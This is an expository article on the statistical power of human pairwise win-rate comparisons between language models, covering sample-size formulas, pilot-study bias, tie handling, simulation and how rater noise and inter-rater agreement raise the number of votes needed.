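# Statistical power of human pairwise win-rate evaluations when raters are noisy

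## What a human win rate measures and what statistical power is

Human pairwise evaluation compares two language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, an expert or a visitor to a website, sees a prompt with one answer from each model and picks one. Each choice is a vote, and a model's win rate is its share of the votes. Researchers could average scores instead, but the averages can be misleading, and a choice between two answers needs no common scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that one rater may keep every score between 0 and 10 on a 100-point scale while another stays between 90 and 100, and that averages of five-point ratings can even reverse which system raters truly prefer.

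Votes vary for reasons unrelated to which model is better, so a small lead may be due to chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study will distinguish a real difference from chance.

### Fifty votes

Suppose a team tests a new model, B, against its current one, A. The team collects one vote on each of 50 prompts, with 28 votes for B and 22 for A, so B's win rate is 56%. If raters could also declare a tie, the team leaves ties out, and the win rate covers only decisive votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) also leaves ties out and treats this as a best case, since a tie favours neither model and counting it can only make a difference harder to detect. The margin, δ, is the win rate minus one half, which is 0.06 in this example. A margin of zero means that votes favour neither model.

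The 56% describes only these 50 votes, but the team wants to know the true win rate, which is the figure it would reach if it kept collecting votes in the same way forever. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 28 votes out of 50, a standard binomial calculation gives a range of about 42% to 70%. The team's data are therefore consistent with A being better by a fair margin and also with B winning more than two-thirds of votes.

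A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is a true win rate of exactly 50%. If that were the true rate, 48% of 50-vote studies would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 22 in either direction, so this split would not be surprising. Researchers usually declare a difference only when a result at least as uneven would occur in no more than 5% of studies under the null hypothesis. This 5% is the significance level, α, the probability they accept of declaring a difference when there is none. With 50 votes and an exact binomial test, B would need at least 33 votes (66%) to meet this threshold.

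Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size, if that difference exists. If B's true win rate is 55%, a 50-vote study has a power of about 8%, so roughly eleven out of twelve teams running such a study would miss the improvement. Researchers commonly treat 80% as the minimum acceptable power. The same calculation can be reversed to find the minimum detectable margin, which is the smallest margin that a study of a given size detects with the chosen power. For 50 votes and 80% power, it is about 0.20, which means a true win rate of 70%. A short formula links margin, significance level and power to the number of votes a study needs.

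Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, consider a larger lead. If 65% of people prefer system B, a sample of 100 people has more than 80% power, while a sample of 25 has about 30%. They also point out that when an underpowered study finds a significant difference, the difference is likely to be exaggerated and sometimes has the wrong sign. In the 50-vote study, for example, a significant result for B requires an observed win rate of at least 66%, which is a margin of at least 0.16 when the true margin is 0.05. About 3% of the study's significant results would favor A.

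An inconclusive result also does not mean that the models are equal. Lee discusses almost the same case, a pilot study with a win rate of 0.56 from 50 votes, and estimates that detecting such a margin with 90% power takes about 731 decisive votes. On Lee's reading, a team that stops at 500 and finds no significant difference has run out of budget rather than shown equivalence. However, the estimate assumes that the pilot's margin is the true one, and 50 votes give only a rough measure of it. Card and colleagues also warn against computing a finished study's power from the difference it observed. That number only restates the significance test. Power is useful before the votes are collected, when the team still has to decide how large a difference it cares about.

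### Where the variation comes from

A second team repeating the study would probably not count exactly 28 votes for B, because it would draw other prompts and recruit other raters. Even the original raters might change their minds, and the models might write different answers.

The choice of prompts affects the win rate because a model's strengths are uneven. If B writes better code and worse poetry, a sample with many coding prompts raises its win rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Both models answer deterministically, so a second run would give the same results, but the lead of two means little because either count would typically change by about five with another sample of 100 questions. This source of variation disappears only when the conclusion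 is limited to those particular questions, as in a driving test with published questions. Most teams want a conclusion about prompts they have not collected.

How a team chooses prompts affects how much results vary from prompt to prompt. Lee compared votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, with votes from MT-Bench, which uses a fixed, curated set of prompts. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. Some of that difference may come from the raters, because prompts rarely recur on Arena, and nobody can separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of the voter when the prompt has only one vote.

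Raters differ in expertise, strictness and taste. Five raters who all like long answers will give consistent results, but those results may not hold for other raters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) compared differences between annotators with other sources of error, using a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. It counted departures from the consensus label as errors. Error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22). Four annotators give only a rough estimate of how much people differ, and judging sentence logic leaves less room for taste than choosing between two chatbot answers.

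There is less data on how often raters contradict their own earlier preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal history, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so the share of outright reversals was at most 32% and probably lower. With only ten people, the 68% could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each rater has a fixed preference that a vote simply records.

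The models also add randomness, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance and gives a different answer when asked again. Wang found that across many automatically scored benchmarks, this randomness typically adds more uncertainty to a comparison of two models than the random selection of questions does. The same may not hold for human votes, since benchmark scores involve no raters. This randomness is easy to overlook. If a team generates each answer once and collects twenty votes on it, the team learns a lot about that answer but nothing about the others the model might have written.

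If every vote comes with a new prompt, a new rater and newly generated answers, each vote reflects all four kinds of variation, and the interval of 42% to 70% accounts for them together. Votes that share a rater or a prompt are not fully independent, so an interval that treats fifty votes from five raters, or on ten prompts, as independent will usually be too narrow.

### The better answer and the preferred answer

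Twenty-two raters in the example chose A. Whether they were wrong depends on what the team wants to know.

A team may want to know which answer is better by some standard, such as factual accuracy or compliance with a written rubric. Each pair then has a right choice, and a vote for the other answer is an error. Or the team may want to know what share of people prefer each model. In that case, a vote for A from someone who likes short answers correctly records that person's taste, even if most raters disagree. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) calls these the objective and subjective models of human labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one stated standard, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own views.

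Whether raters are asked for their own opinion or told to apply a standard can change their votes. Röttger and colleagues split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who gave their personal feeling agreed 74% of the time on average, and those who applied detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time. The third group was told to apply a standard but got only a short definition of hate speech, and it agreed 73% of the time, no more than the group giving personal opinions. So a team that asks raters which answer is "better" without defining the word is probably collecting preferences, even if it meant to collect something else.

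"Noise" therefore means different things under the two questions. Rater noise in the broad sense is any variation in votes on the same pair of answers, whether it comes from slips, guessing or taste. How much of it a team should want to remove depends on the question:

| Why a rater votes against the majority | Question: which answer is better? | Question: what do people prefer? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclick, fatigue or a guess | Error | Error |
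| A taste for shorter answers | Error, unless the standard rewards brevity | Data |
| Another sensible reading of a vague prompt | Error, or a fault in the prompt | Data |

Chew and colleagues show that the same labels can give quite different pictures of where error comes from, depending on how error is defined. When they counted an annotator as wrong only if that annotator later rejected their own label, the ranking of sources reversed. The spread between annotators rose to 1.19, and the spread between items fell to 0.05. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, while the odds of annotators later rejecting their own label were about a third lower. The researchers used the pattern of labels itself to identify ambiguous items, which somewhat inflates the first of these two figures.

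Some disagreement between raters is a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair of answers. Raters took opposite sides, with at least one of them having more than a slight preference, on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. From samples of these pairs, the researchers concluded that factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and sensible people could easily disagree about whether one model's 356-word answer was better than the other's 53-word answer.

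This is good evidence that taste matters, but weaker evidence against carelessness as a cause. The list of causes that Zhang and colleagues used includes errors in the models' answers but not inattentive raters. Nearly any pair of answers also differs in length, so a length difference can be found even when a rater clicked the wrong button. And if people fail to repeat their own choices as often as the ten participants above did, two raters with identical tastes would also disagree a good part of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that obscures the true label and "signal" for disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience. The distinction is sound, but a single vote is not enough to tell the two apart. Repeat votes by the same person help, because a rater should repeat a choice based on stable taste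 but not a slip.

The two goals also call for different remedies. A team looking for the better answer can train its raters, tighten the instructions, or take the majority of several votes on each pair. Errors that fall evenly on both sides pull the win rate towards 50%, so removing them makes a real difference easier to detect. The same steps would distort the result for a team measuring preferences. For example, if 60% of people prefer B's answer on every prompt, the win rate is 60%, but the share of prompts on which most raters prefer B is 100%. A reader who mistook the second figure for the win rate would think that nobody liked A. This team needs raters who represent the people whose preferences it wants to measure. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, in which the researcher defines a target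 population and recruits to match it.

A win rate can measure preferences accurately and still mislead someone choosing between two models, because each vote records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a model that sometimes fails catastrophically may win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people would rather not use.

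## Calculating how many votes a comparison needs

If every vote is independent, the number of votes a comparison needs is approximately

n ≈ (z(α/2) + z(power))² / (4δ²)

Here n is the number of decisive votes, and the two z values are distances from the mean of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. At the 5% significance level, z(α/2) is 1.96, because 5% of the distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides. For 80% power, z(power) is 0.84, because 80% of the distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 90% power, it is 1.28. With a true win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives about 785 votes for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

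### Where the formula comes from

If a vote for B counts as 1 and a vote for A as 0, B's observed win rate is the average of the votes. A single vote has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is B's true win rate. This variance is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.2475 when p is 55%, close enough to use 0.25 for both. The average of n independent votes has a variance of 0.25/n. The square root of this, 1/(2√n), is the standard error, which measures how far the observed win rate typically falls from the true one.

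A study detects B's lead when the observed win rate passes the significance threshold. If the models were equal, observed win rates would centre on 50%, so the threshold sits 1.96 standard errors above 50%. If B's true win rate is 55%, they centre on 55% instead, and 80% of studies pass the threshold when it lies 0.84 standard errors below 55%. The margin therefore has to span 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

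δ = 2.80 / (2√n)

Solving for n gives the formula. With 785 votes, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points and the threshold is about 53.5%. The table applies the formula to other win rates, at the 5% significance level:

| True win rate | Margin (δ) | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,623 | 26,269 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
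| 60% | 0.10 | 197 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 50 | 66 |

Halving the win rate's margin over 50% quadruples the votes needed, so detecting a 60% win rate takes 197 votes and detecting 55% takes 785. Power and significance level matter much less. Raising power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to the votes, and tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% raises the votes needed to detect a 55% win rate from 785 to 1,168.

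The formula slightly underestimates the number of votes needed. With 785 votes, an exact binomial test has about 79% power at a true win rate of 55%. *Sample sizes required*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, uses separate variances for the two win rates, which gives 783 votes, then adds a correction of 1/δ, or 20 votes, for a total of 803. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models judging medical answers favour their own, used a similar calculation and arrived at about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. The short formula gives 117. Differences this small don't matter when the true margin isn't known to within a few points.

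### Choosing the margin

The team has to choose a margin for the formula before collecting votes, and it should use the smallest one that would change its decision. Suppose B costs more to run than A, and the team would switch to B only if it won at least 55% of votes. The team should then plan for a margin of 0.05. If B's true win rate is 52%, the study will probably miss the difference, but the team would not have switched for a lead that small.

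Medical researchers plan trials in the same way. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* bases a trial's size on a difference that stakeholders consider realistic or important. For machine translation, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann recommend in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) that a study be able to detect any difference large enough to matter in practice, though they accept that the budget often determines its size.

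A significant result in a study planned this way shows that B's win rate is above 50%, not that it has reached 55%. For example, an observed win rate of 54% from 785 votes is significant, but its confidence interval runs from about 50.5% to 57.5%. A team that must be sure B's win rate is at least 55% has to test against 55% instead of 50%, and that test is likely to give a significant result only if B's true win rate is above 55%.

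The formula uses the margin in the votes raters cast, including their mistakes. A team that starts from how often B's answer is truly better needs to adjust for those mistakes before using the table.

### Why a pilot should not set the number of votes

Lee instead suggests collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. For example, a pilot with 28 of 50 votes for one option gives an estimate of 731 votes for 90% power.

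That estimate depends heavily on a few votes. If two of B's 28 supporters had chosen A, the split would have been 26 to 24 and the formula would give 6,568 votes. If two of A's supporters had chosen B, the split would have been 30 to 20 and the formula would give 263. The pilot's 95% confidence interval for B's win rate runs from 42% to 70%. At 70%, 66 votes would be enough, but at 50% no number would be, because there is no difference to detect. The direction of the lead is also uncertain. When B's true win rate is 55%, a pilot of 50 votes fails to put B ahead about 28% of the time.

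The problem gets worse when a team also uses the pilot to decide whether to continue, because it drops comparisons that looked weak by chance and keeps those that looked strong by chance. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. Suppose B's true win rate is 55%, and a team runs the full study only if at least 28 of 50 pilot votes favour B. If the team then chooses the number of votes from the pilot's margin, aiming for 80% power, its full studies will average only about 35% power. For example, a pilot with 35 votes for B leads to a full study of 50 votes, which has little chance of detecting the real margin.

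Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, makes the more basic objection that a study's size should depend on the effect worth finding, not on a pilot's estimate of the effect it may find. This would apply even to a very precise pilot. If the pilot correctly estimates B's win rate at 70%, the team learns that a small study will probably detect the lead. But if the correct estimate is 51%, B's lead is too small to matter, and the team has no reason to buy 20,000 votes to confirm it.

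Lee has evidence that early votes are informative. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, the margins after the first 50 votes ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as the final margins (a rank correlation of 0.93). Every pair within 0.10 of even after 50 votes remained hard to separate later. But the full set of pairs ranged from nearly even to very one-sided, so the correlation mainly shows that 50 votes are enough to distinguish a large margin from a small one. They are too few to distinguish a margin of 0.06 from one of 0.02, which a team needs to do when choosing between 700 and 7,000 votes.

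A pilot is useful as a rough screen. If B wins 40 of 50 votes, the team may not need a larger study. A pilot can also estimate quantities that the team has no reason to choose itself. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists several, including how much outcomes vary and how similar results are within a group. For pairwise votes, a pilot can show the share of ties, how often raters agree, what each vote costs and whether raters understand the instructions. Fifty votes give only rough estimates of these, as they do of the margin, but an error in the tie share usually changes the required number of votes by a fraction, while an error in the margin can change it tenfold.

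### Comparing the number with the budget

The team can then compare the number of votes it needs with the number it has the budget to collect. At 80% power, the minimum detectable margin over 50% with n votes is about 1.40/√n. With 500 votes, the team can detect a win rate of about 56.3% or higher. If it wants to detect a 55% win rate, 500 votes give it about 61% power.

Because the true difference is unknown, it helps to calculate power over a range of possible differences, as Card and colleagues recommend. A study of 785 votes has 39% power if the true win rate is 53%, 61% if it is 54%, 80% if it is 55% and 92% if it is 56%.

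If the budget is too small, the team can raise more money, settle for detecting a larger margin, or decide not to run the study. It can also switch to a curated set of prompts on which the models differ more, as Lee suggests. This can reduce the number of votes needed, but the result then applies to those prompts and may not hold for the ones users write. The team should not keep adding votes until the difference becomes significant. Card and colleagues point out that this can eventually produce a significant result even when there is no difference.

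Evaluations often have too few ratings to detect the differences between the systems they compare. Wei and colleagues examined 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 human ratings per system on a 100-point scale. For English to French, the median difference was 1.2 points, but at least 95% of comparisons were significant only when the difference reached about 3.8 points. The same square rule applies to average ratings, so detecting the median difference as reliably would take about ten times as many ratings.

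### How large margins are in practice

Lee's data give some idea of how often two language models are close. They cover 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, and 15 pairs on MT-Bench. The votes required are for 90% power:

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin, all pairs | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Votes needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
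| Pairs within 0.10 of even | 6 | 3 |
| Median margin, these close pairs | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Votes needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Most of these comparisons were easy to decide. A margin of 0.321 is a win rate of about 82%, and a few dozen votes are enough to detect it. The close pairs needed hundreds or thousands of votes.

The counts of close pairs are too small to support precise figures. The MT-Bench requirement of 1,878 votes is the median of three pairs, so it describes a single pair of models. The table is therefore not good evidence that close pairs are harder to separate on MT-Bench than on Arena. Lee also estimated the margin that the closest tenth of MT-Bench pairs fall below, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.230. Across that interval, the number of votes needed ranges from about 50 to more than 45,000.

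The pairs in Lee's data are also not a random sample of the comparisons that teams make. A developer usually compares a new version of a model with the previous one, and these are likely to be closer than two models picked from a public leaderboard. The share of close pairs may therefore be lower in Lee's data than in the comparisons teams make.

Lee found a larger share, 27 of 66 pairs, on BigCodeArena, a site where people run computer code and then vote on it, but that count includes pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. A pair with a true win rate of 0.70 will appear within 0.10 of even in about a third of ten-vote samples, so some of the 27 probably have large true margins.

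Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) were much more optimistic, concluding in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that about 50 examples are enough to tell which of two models people prefer. They hired professional proofreaders to rank summaries by three models, FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4, for 100 articles from each of three news sources. This gave nine comparisons, three pairs of models on each source. They drew 1,000 smaller samples from each set of 100 articles and checked whether the same model won as in the full set. They report that it always did when the samples had 50 articles.

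The winning margins explain most of the difference between this conclusion and Lee's. In seven of the nine comparisons, the winner took between 68% and 90% of the rankings. Detecting a 68% win rate with 80% power takes about 61 votes, and detecting a 79% win rate takes about 24. The other two win rates were 58% and 54%, which take about 307 and 1,227 votes. The formula therefore supports Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that 50 to 100 examples are enough for models as different as most of theirs, but the two close comparisons need more.

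Their check could not reveal this because it drew the smaller samples from the same 100 articles, so it did not test how well 50 articles predict the result on new ones, which is what a team wants to know. If StableLM's true win rate over FlanT5 were 54%, as in the full set of CNN/Daily Mail articles, FlanT5 would lead in about 24% of fresh samples of 50 votes. The published win rates also contain an error somewhere. In one CNN/Daily Mail comparison, the smaller samples average about 68% and the full set is at 79%, but samples drawn from the same articles should average close to the full figure.

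*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that human evaluations of summaries typically use 50 to 100 examples. On news articles, samples of that size gave 80% power only when the two systems differed by more than 5 points on ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic score of the share of a reference summary's words that appear in the system's summary.

### Ties and forced choices

The formula gives the number of decisive votes, n, so a team that lets raters declare a tie has to collect more than n votes. If a share t of votes are ties and the team drops them, it needs n/(1 − t) votes in total. With 30% ties, getting 785 decisive votes takes about 1,121 votes.

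Counting each tie as half a vote for each model requires the same number of votes. Ties pull the average towards 50%, which shrinks the margin from δ to (1 − t)δ. They also shrink the variance of a vote from 0.25 to 0.25(1 − t), because a tie scores exactly one half and adds no variation around 50%. The required number of votes is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the margin, so it is again n/(1 − t).

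Lee reports that counting ties as half votes reduces the margin at the close end of the Arena pairs from 0.133 to 0.105 and raises the requirement from 186 votes to 300. The smaller margin would produce almost exactly this increase if the variance stayed at 0.25, so the calculation appears to omit the fall in variance. Including it would give a requirement of about 235 votes in total, the same as for dropping the ties.

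Ties are more common when models are close, which is also when a comparison needs more votes. In Lee's Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs within 0.10 of even. A team planning to detect a 55% win rate should therefore allow for the higher tie rate, which raises the total from 886 votes to about 995.

Some teams remove the tie option and make every rater choose. If raters who see no difference then guess, their guesses split evenly and the margin shrinks to (1 − t)δ, just as it does with half votes. But guesses vary as much as other votes, and ties don't, so the variance stays at 0.25 and the team needs n/(1 − t)² votes. With 30% of raters indifferent, the observed win rate is 53.5% instead of 55% under either method, but removing the tie option raises the requirement from about 1,121 votes to about 1,602.

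Forcing a choice can still require fewer votes if raters who would have declared a tie have a slight preference. In the same example, the two methods need equal numbers of votes when these raters choose B about 52.3% of the time, and forcing a choice needs fewer when they choose B more often than that. A team can check this in advance by letting raters declare a tie and then asking which answer they would pick if they had to, although distinguishing 52.3% from 50% would take thousands of these picks.

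### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes that votes are independent, that there are two models, and that the team will use a simple test on the win rate. When one of these assumptions fails, the team can estimate power by simulation. Card and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Choose the statistical test that the real study will use.
2. Write a program that generates votes like those the study will collect, using an assumed win rate and any other quantities that matter, such as how much raters differ.
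3. Generate thousands of artificial studies of the planned size and run the test on each.
4. Count the share of studies with a significant result in the right direction. This share is the estimated power.

The team then changes the number of votes and repeats the procedure until the power is high enough. Before adding complications, the team can check the program on the simplest case by drawing 785 votes that each have a 55% chance of favouring B. The estimated power should match the 79% from the exact calculation. With 10,000 artificial studies, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point.

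Simulation is most useful when votes share raters or prompts. Card and colleagues warn that a simulation that treats all raters as identical can overestimate power. They simulated studies in which people rate the output of two systems on a scale, with variation between raters and items estimated from earlier datasets. The most common design in the papers they surveyed had three raters and 100 items. With variation typical of the earlier datasets, this design was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item. These figures are for ratings and do not carry over directly to pairwise votes, but the same method can be used for both.

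The main difficulty is choosing realistic values for the program. The rating simulations needed seven values, including how much raters differ in general and how much they differ in their response to each model. Published studies rarely report these. A simulation with invented values is no more reliable than the formula, but the team can at least run it with low and high values for each unknown and check whether its plan gives enough statistical power in both cases.

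Simulation also lets a team choose its own definition of power. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) compared 24 systems that turn recordings into written music, with each participant making 30 pairwise choices. The researchers wanted a reliable ranking of all 24 systems, so they defined power as the probability of recovering the correct ranking. Under their more cautious assumptions, 80 participants was the smallest number they tested that reached 90% power. They recruited 106, who made 3,180 valid choices, an average of fewer than 12 for each of the 276 possible pairs of systems. That is far too few to separate two similar systems using only the votes between them, but a ranking also uses each system's results against all the others.

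## How rater noise raises the number of votes

Suppose B gives the better answer on 55% of prompts. If raters always recognise the better answer, B wins 55% of votes, and a team needs 785 votes to detect its lead with 80% power. If raters pick the worse answer 20% of the time, B wins only 53% of votes, and the team needs about 2,180.

### When every vote is equally likely to be wrong

The simplest model of rater noise assumes that one answer in every pair is better and that each vote has the same probability, ε, of going to the other one. This probability is the flip rate. If B's answer is better on a share p of prompts, B gets votes from raters who correctly choose its better answers, with probability p(1 − ε), and from raters who mistakenly choose its worse ones, with probability (1 − p)ε. The sum is B's observed win rate:

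observed win rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the observed margin is (1 − 2ε) times the margin that error-free raters would produce. The votes needed are proportional to 1/δ², so they grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table applies this to a true win rate of 55%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level:

| Flip rate (ε) | Observed win rate | Factor | Votes needed |
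|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 1 | 785 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 1.56 | 1,227 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 2.78 | 2,181 |
| 0.25 | 52.5% | 4 | 3,140 |
| 0.3 | 52% | 6.25 | 4,906 |

A team that ignores a flip rate of 0.2 and stops at 785 votes has 39% power instead of 80%. If raters have different flip rates and each vote comes from a randomly chosen rater, the table and formula still apply with the average flip rate.

Rater noise raises the number of votes needed because it shrinks the win rate's margin over 50%. It barely changes the variance of a single vote. When noise lowers the win rate from 55% to 53%, that variance rises only from 0.2475 to 0.2491, and it can never exceed 0.25.

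For the same reason, the team cannot detect rater noise from a confidence interval. With 2,180 votes and an observed win rate of 53%, the 95% interval runs from 50.9% to 55.1%, whether or not the raters make errors. To get an interval for how often B's answer is really better, the team has to divide each endpoint's distance from 50% by 0.6, which gives 51.5% to 58.5%. The team needs to know the flip rate to make this correction. 785 error-free votes would have given the same corrected interval.

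Votes from Chatbot Arena show the shrinkage. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students, acting as experts, judge a sample of the site's comparisons again and check facts with a search engine. GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of visitors' votes against Llama 2 13B, but 89.4% and 86.9% of the votes of two experts. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it won 76.3% of visitors' votes, but 82.5% and 89.4% of the experts'. If the experts' average were the truth, the visitors' flip rates would be about 9% and 13%. These estimates are rough because the two experts differed by about seven points on the GPT-3.5 Turbo comparisons.

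### Estimating the flip rate from agreement

Most teams can't count mistakes directly, because they don't know which answer is better. They can ask two raters to vote on the same pairs and count how often the votes match. Under the flip model, two raters agree when both are right, with probability (1 − ε)², or both are wrong, with probability ε². Their agreement, a, is therefore

a = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

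If ε is the rate at which raters flip their votes and a is the rate at which two raters agree, then 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², and the number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1/(2a − 1). For example, a flip rate of 20% produces 68% agreement, so the evaluation needs 2.78 times as many votes.

The factor by which rater noise multiplies the required number of votes is hard to estimate when agreement is low. It is 5 at 60% agreement and 12.5 at 54%. At 50%, raters are guessing and no number of votes is enough. If a team measures 60% agreement on 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50% to 70%, so the factor could be anything from 2.5 upwards.

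The conversion also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If two raters believe the same false claim in an answer, they agree on the wrong vote, and the team underestimates the flip rate.

### When errors gather on close pairs

Pairs of nearly equal answers are probably harder to judge than pairs with one useless answer, but the flip model treats them as equally hard. Two recent studies, both of which used language models to identify close pairs, suggest that people do find such pairs harder. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people judged 50 pairs on which three language-model judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the first group and 38% of the second. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found people more consistent on pairs of arguments that a language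 model had rated far apart.

A second model of rater noise allows for this. Suppose the quality gap between B's answer and A's varies across prompts, with a small mean μ in B's favor and variance s². A rater perceives this gap with a random error of variance σ² and votes for whichever answer seems better. The error is more likely to change the vote when the gap is small.

If the gaps and errors follow normal distributions, B's answer is better on a share Φ(μ/s) of prompts, where Φ is the normal distribution function. B's observed win rate is Φ(μ/√(s² + σ²)), because the error adds to the spread of the gaps. When the models are close, Φ is almost a straight line, so the margin shrinks by s/√(s² + σ²) and the votes needed grow by

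1 + σ²/s²

If raters' errors vary as much as the quality gaps do (σ = s), the factor is 2, and detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 1,570 votes. Two raters then agree on 66.7% of pairs. A team that used this agreement rate in the flip model would get a factor of 3 and plan for 2,355 votes. If the team somehow knew the raters' error rate, 25% here, and used that instead, it would get a factor of 4 and plan for 3,140 votes.

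The flip model overestimates the number of votes needed in this example because it assumes that raters make errors equally often whether A's or B's answer is better. When B is slightly ahead, it tends to win by larger gaps than it loses by, and raters notice larger gaps more reliably. Here they get about 24% of the pairs wrong when B's answer is better and about 26% when A's is. Because of this small difference, errors reduce B's measured lead by less than the flip model predicts.

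The same correction applies to raters who are wrong 20% of the time. The figure of 2,180 votes assumes that they err equally often on easy and hard pairs. If they err more often on pairs that are closer in quality, noise multiplies the required number of votes by about 1.53, and the team needs about 1,200 votes.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used a similar model for translations that people had rated from 0 to 100. They separated the variation in ratings into real differences between translations and noise from raters, then calculated how well a "perfect annotator" who always gives each translation its average score would do. About 300 ratings from this annotator were as informative as 600 ordinary ones. This result does not apply directly to votes, because noise adds scatter to ratings but shrinks the margin in votes. Even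 the perfect annotator would need at least 10,000 ratings to detect a small difference of one point, because translations vary so much in quality.

The flip model can also underestimate the number of votes needed when errors are concentrated on some prompts. Suppose raters never err on half the prompts but have to guess on the other half because they cannot check the facts. If B's answer is better on 55% of each half, its observed win rate is 52.5%, and the evaluation needs 4 times as many votes as it would with error-free raters. But the raters agree on 75% of pairs, which implies a factor of only 2 under the flip model. Agreement alone therefore does not determine the number of votes needed, and an estimate based on it can be too high or too low.

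### Published agreement rates

Many studies report agreement between raters, but they don't all count ties the same way. The conversion to votes needs the agreement between raters who each chose one of the two answers. If a study counts "tie" as a separate choice, a rater who chooses it disagrees with one who slightly prefers B, although neither preferred A.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports and chose the report they preferred. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all of them agreed on 57.8% of pairs. When three raters must choose between two answers, they are either unanimous or split two to one, so 57.8% unanimity implies that two raters agree about 71.9% of the time. This is close to the published 71.4%, so the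 two figures are consistent with two-way choices.

Lv and colleagues' dataset is also closer than most to what a team faces when it tests a new version of its own model. They removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, so few of the pairs were easy. In *GDPval* (2025), experts who compared work by AI models with work by human professionals agreed at about the same rate, 71%.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found higher agreement on answers to questions about scientific literature. A second expert judged 400 comparisons and agreed with the first 82% of the time. Raters on the site can also vote "tie" or "both bad", and 11% of all votes were of these kinds. The 82% seems to include such votes, because the weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76, while evenly divided two-way votes would give 0.64. The experts may therefore have chosen opposite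 sides on fewer than 18% of pairs.

Three of the authors also reviewed 133 votes from the wider public and judged 12 (9%) to be wrong. That is close to the 10% flip rate implied by 82% agreement, although with 133 votes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

*TaP* (2025), which also offered a tie option, reports agreement of nearly 80% on answers to 300 prompts. The table converts these rates into votes for a true win rate of 55%, under both models of rater noise:

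| Study | Agreement | Options besides the two answers | Votes if errors are even | Votes if errors follow the quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 82% | Tie, both bad | 1,226 | 930 |
| *TaP* | about 80% | Tie | 1,308 | 970 |
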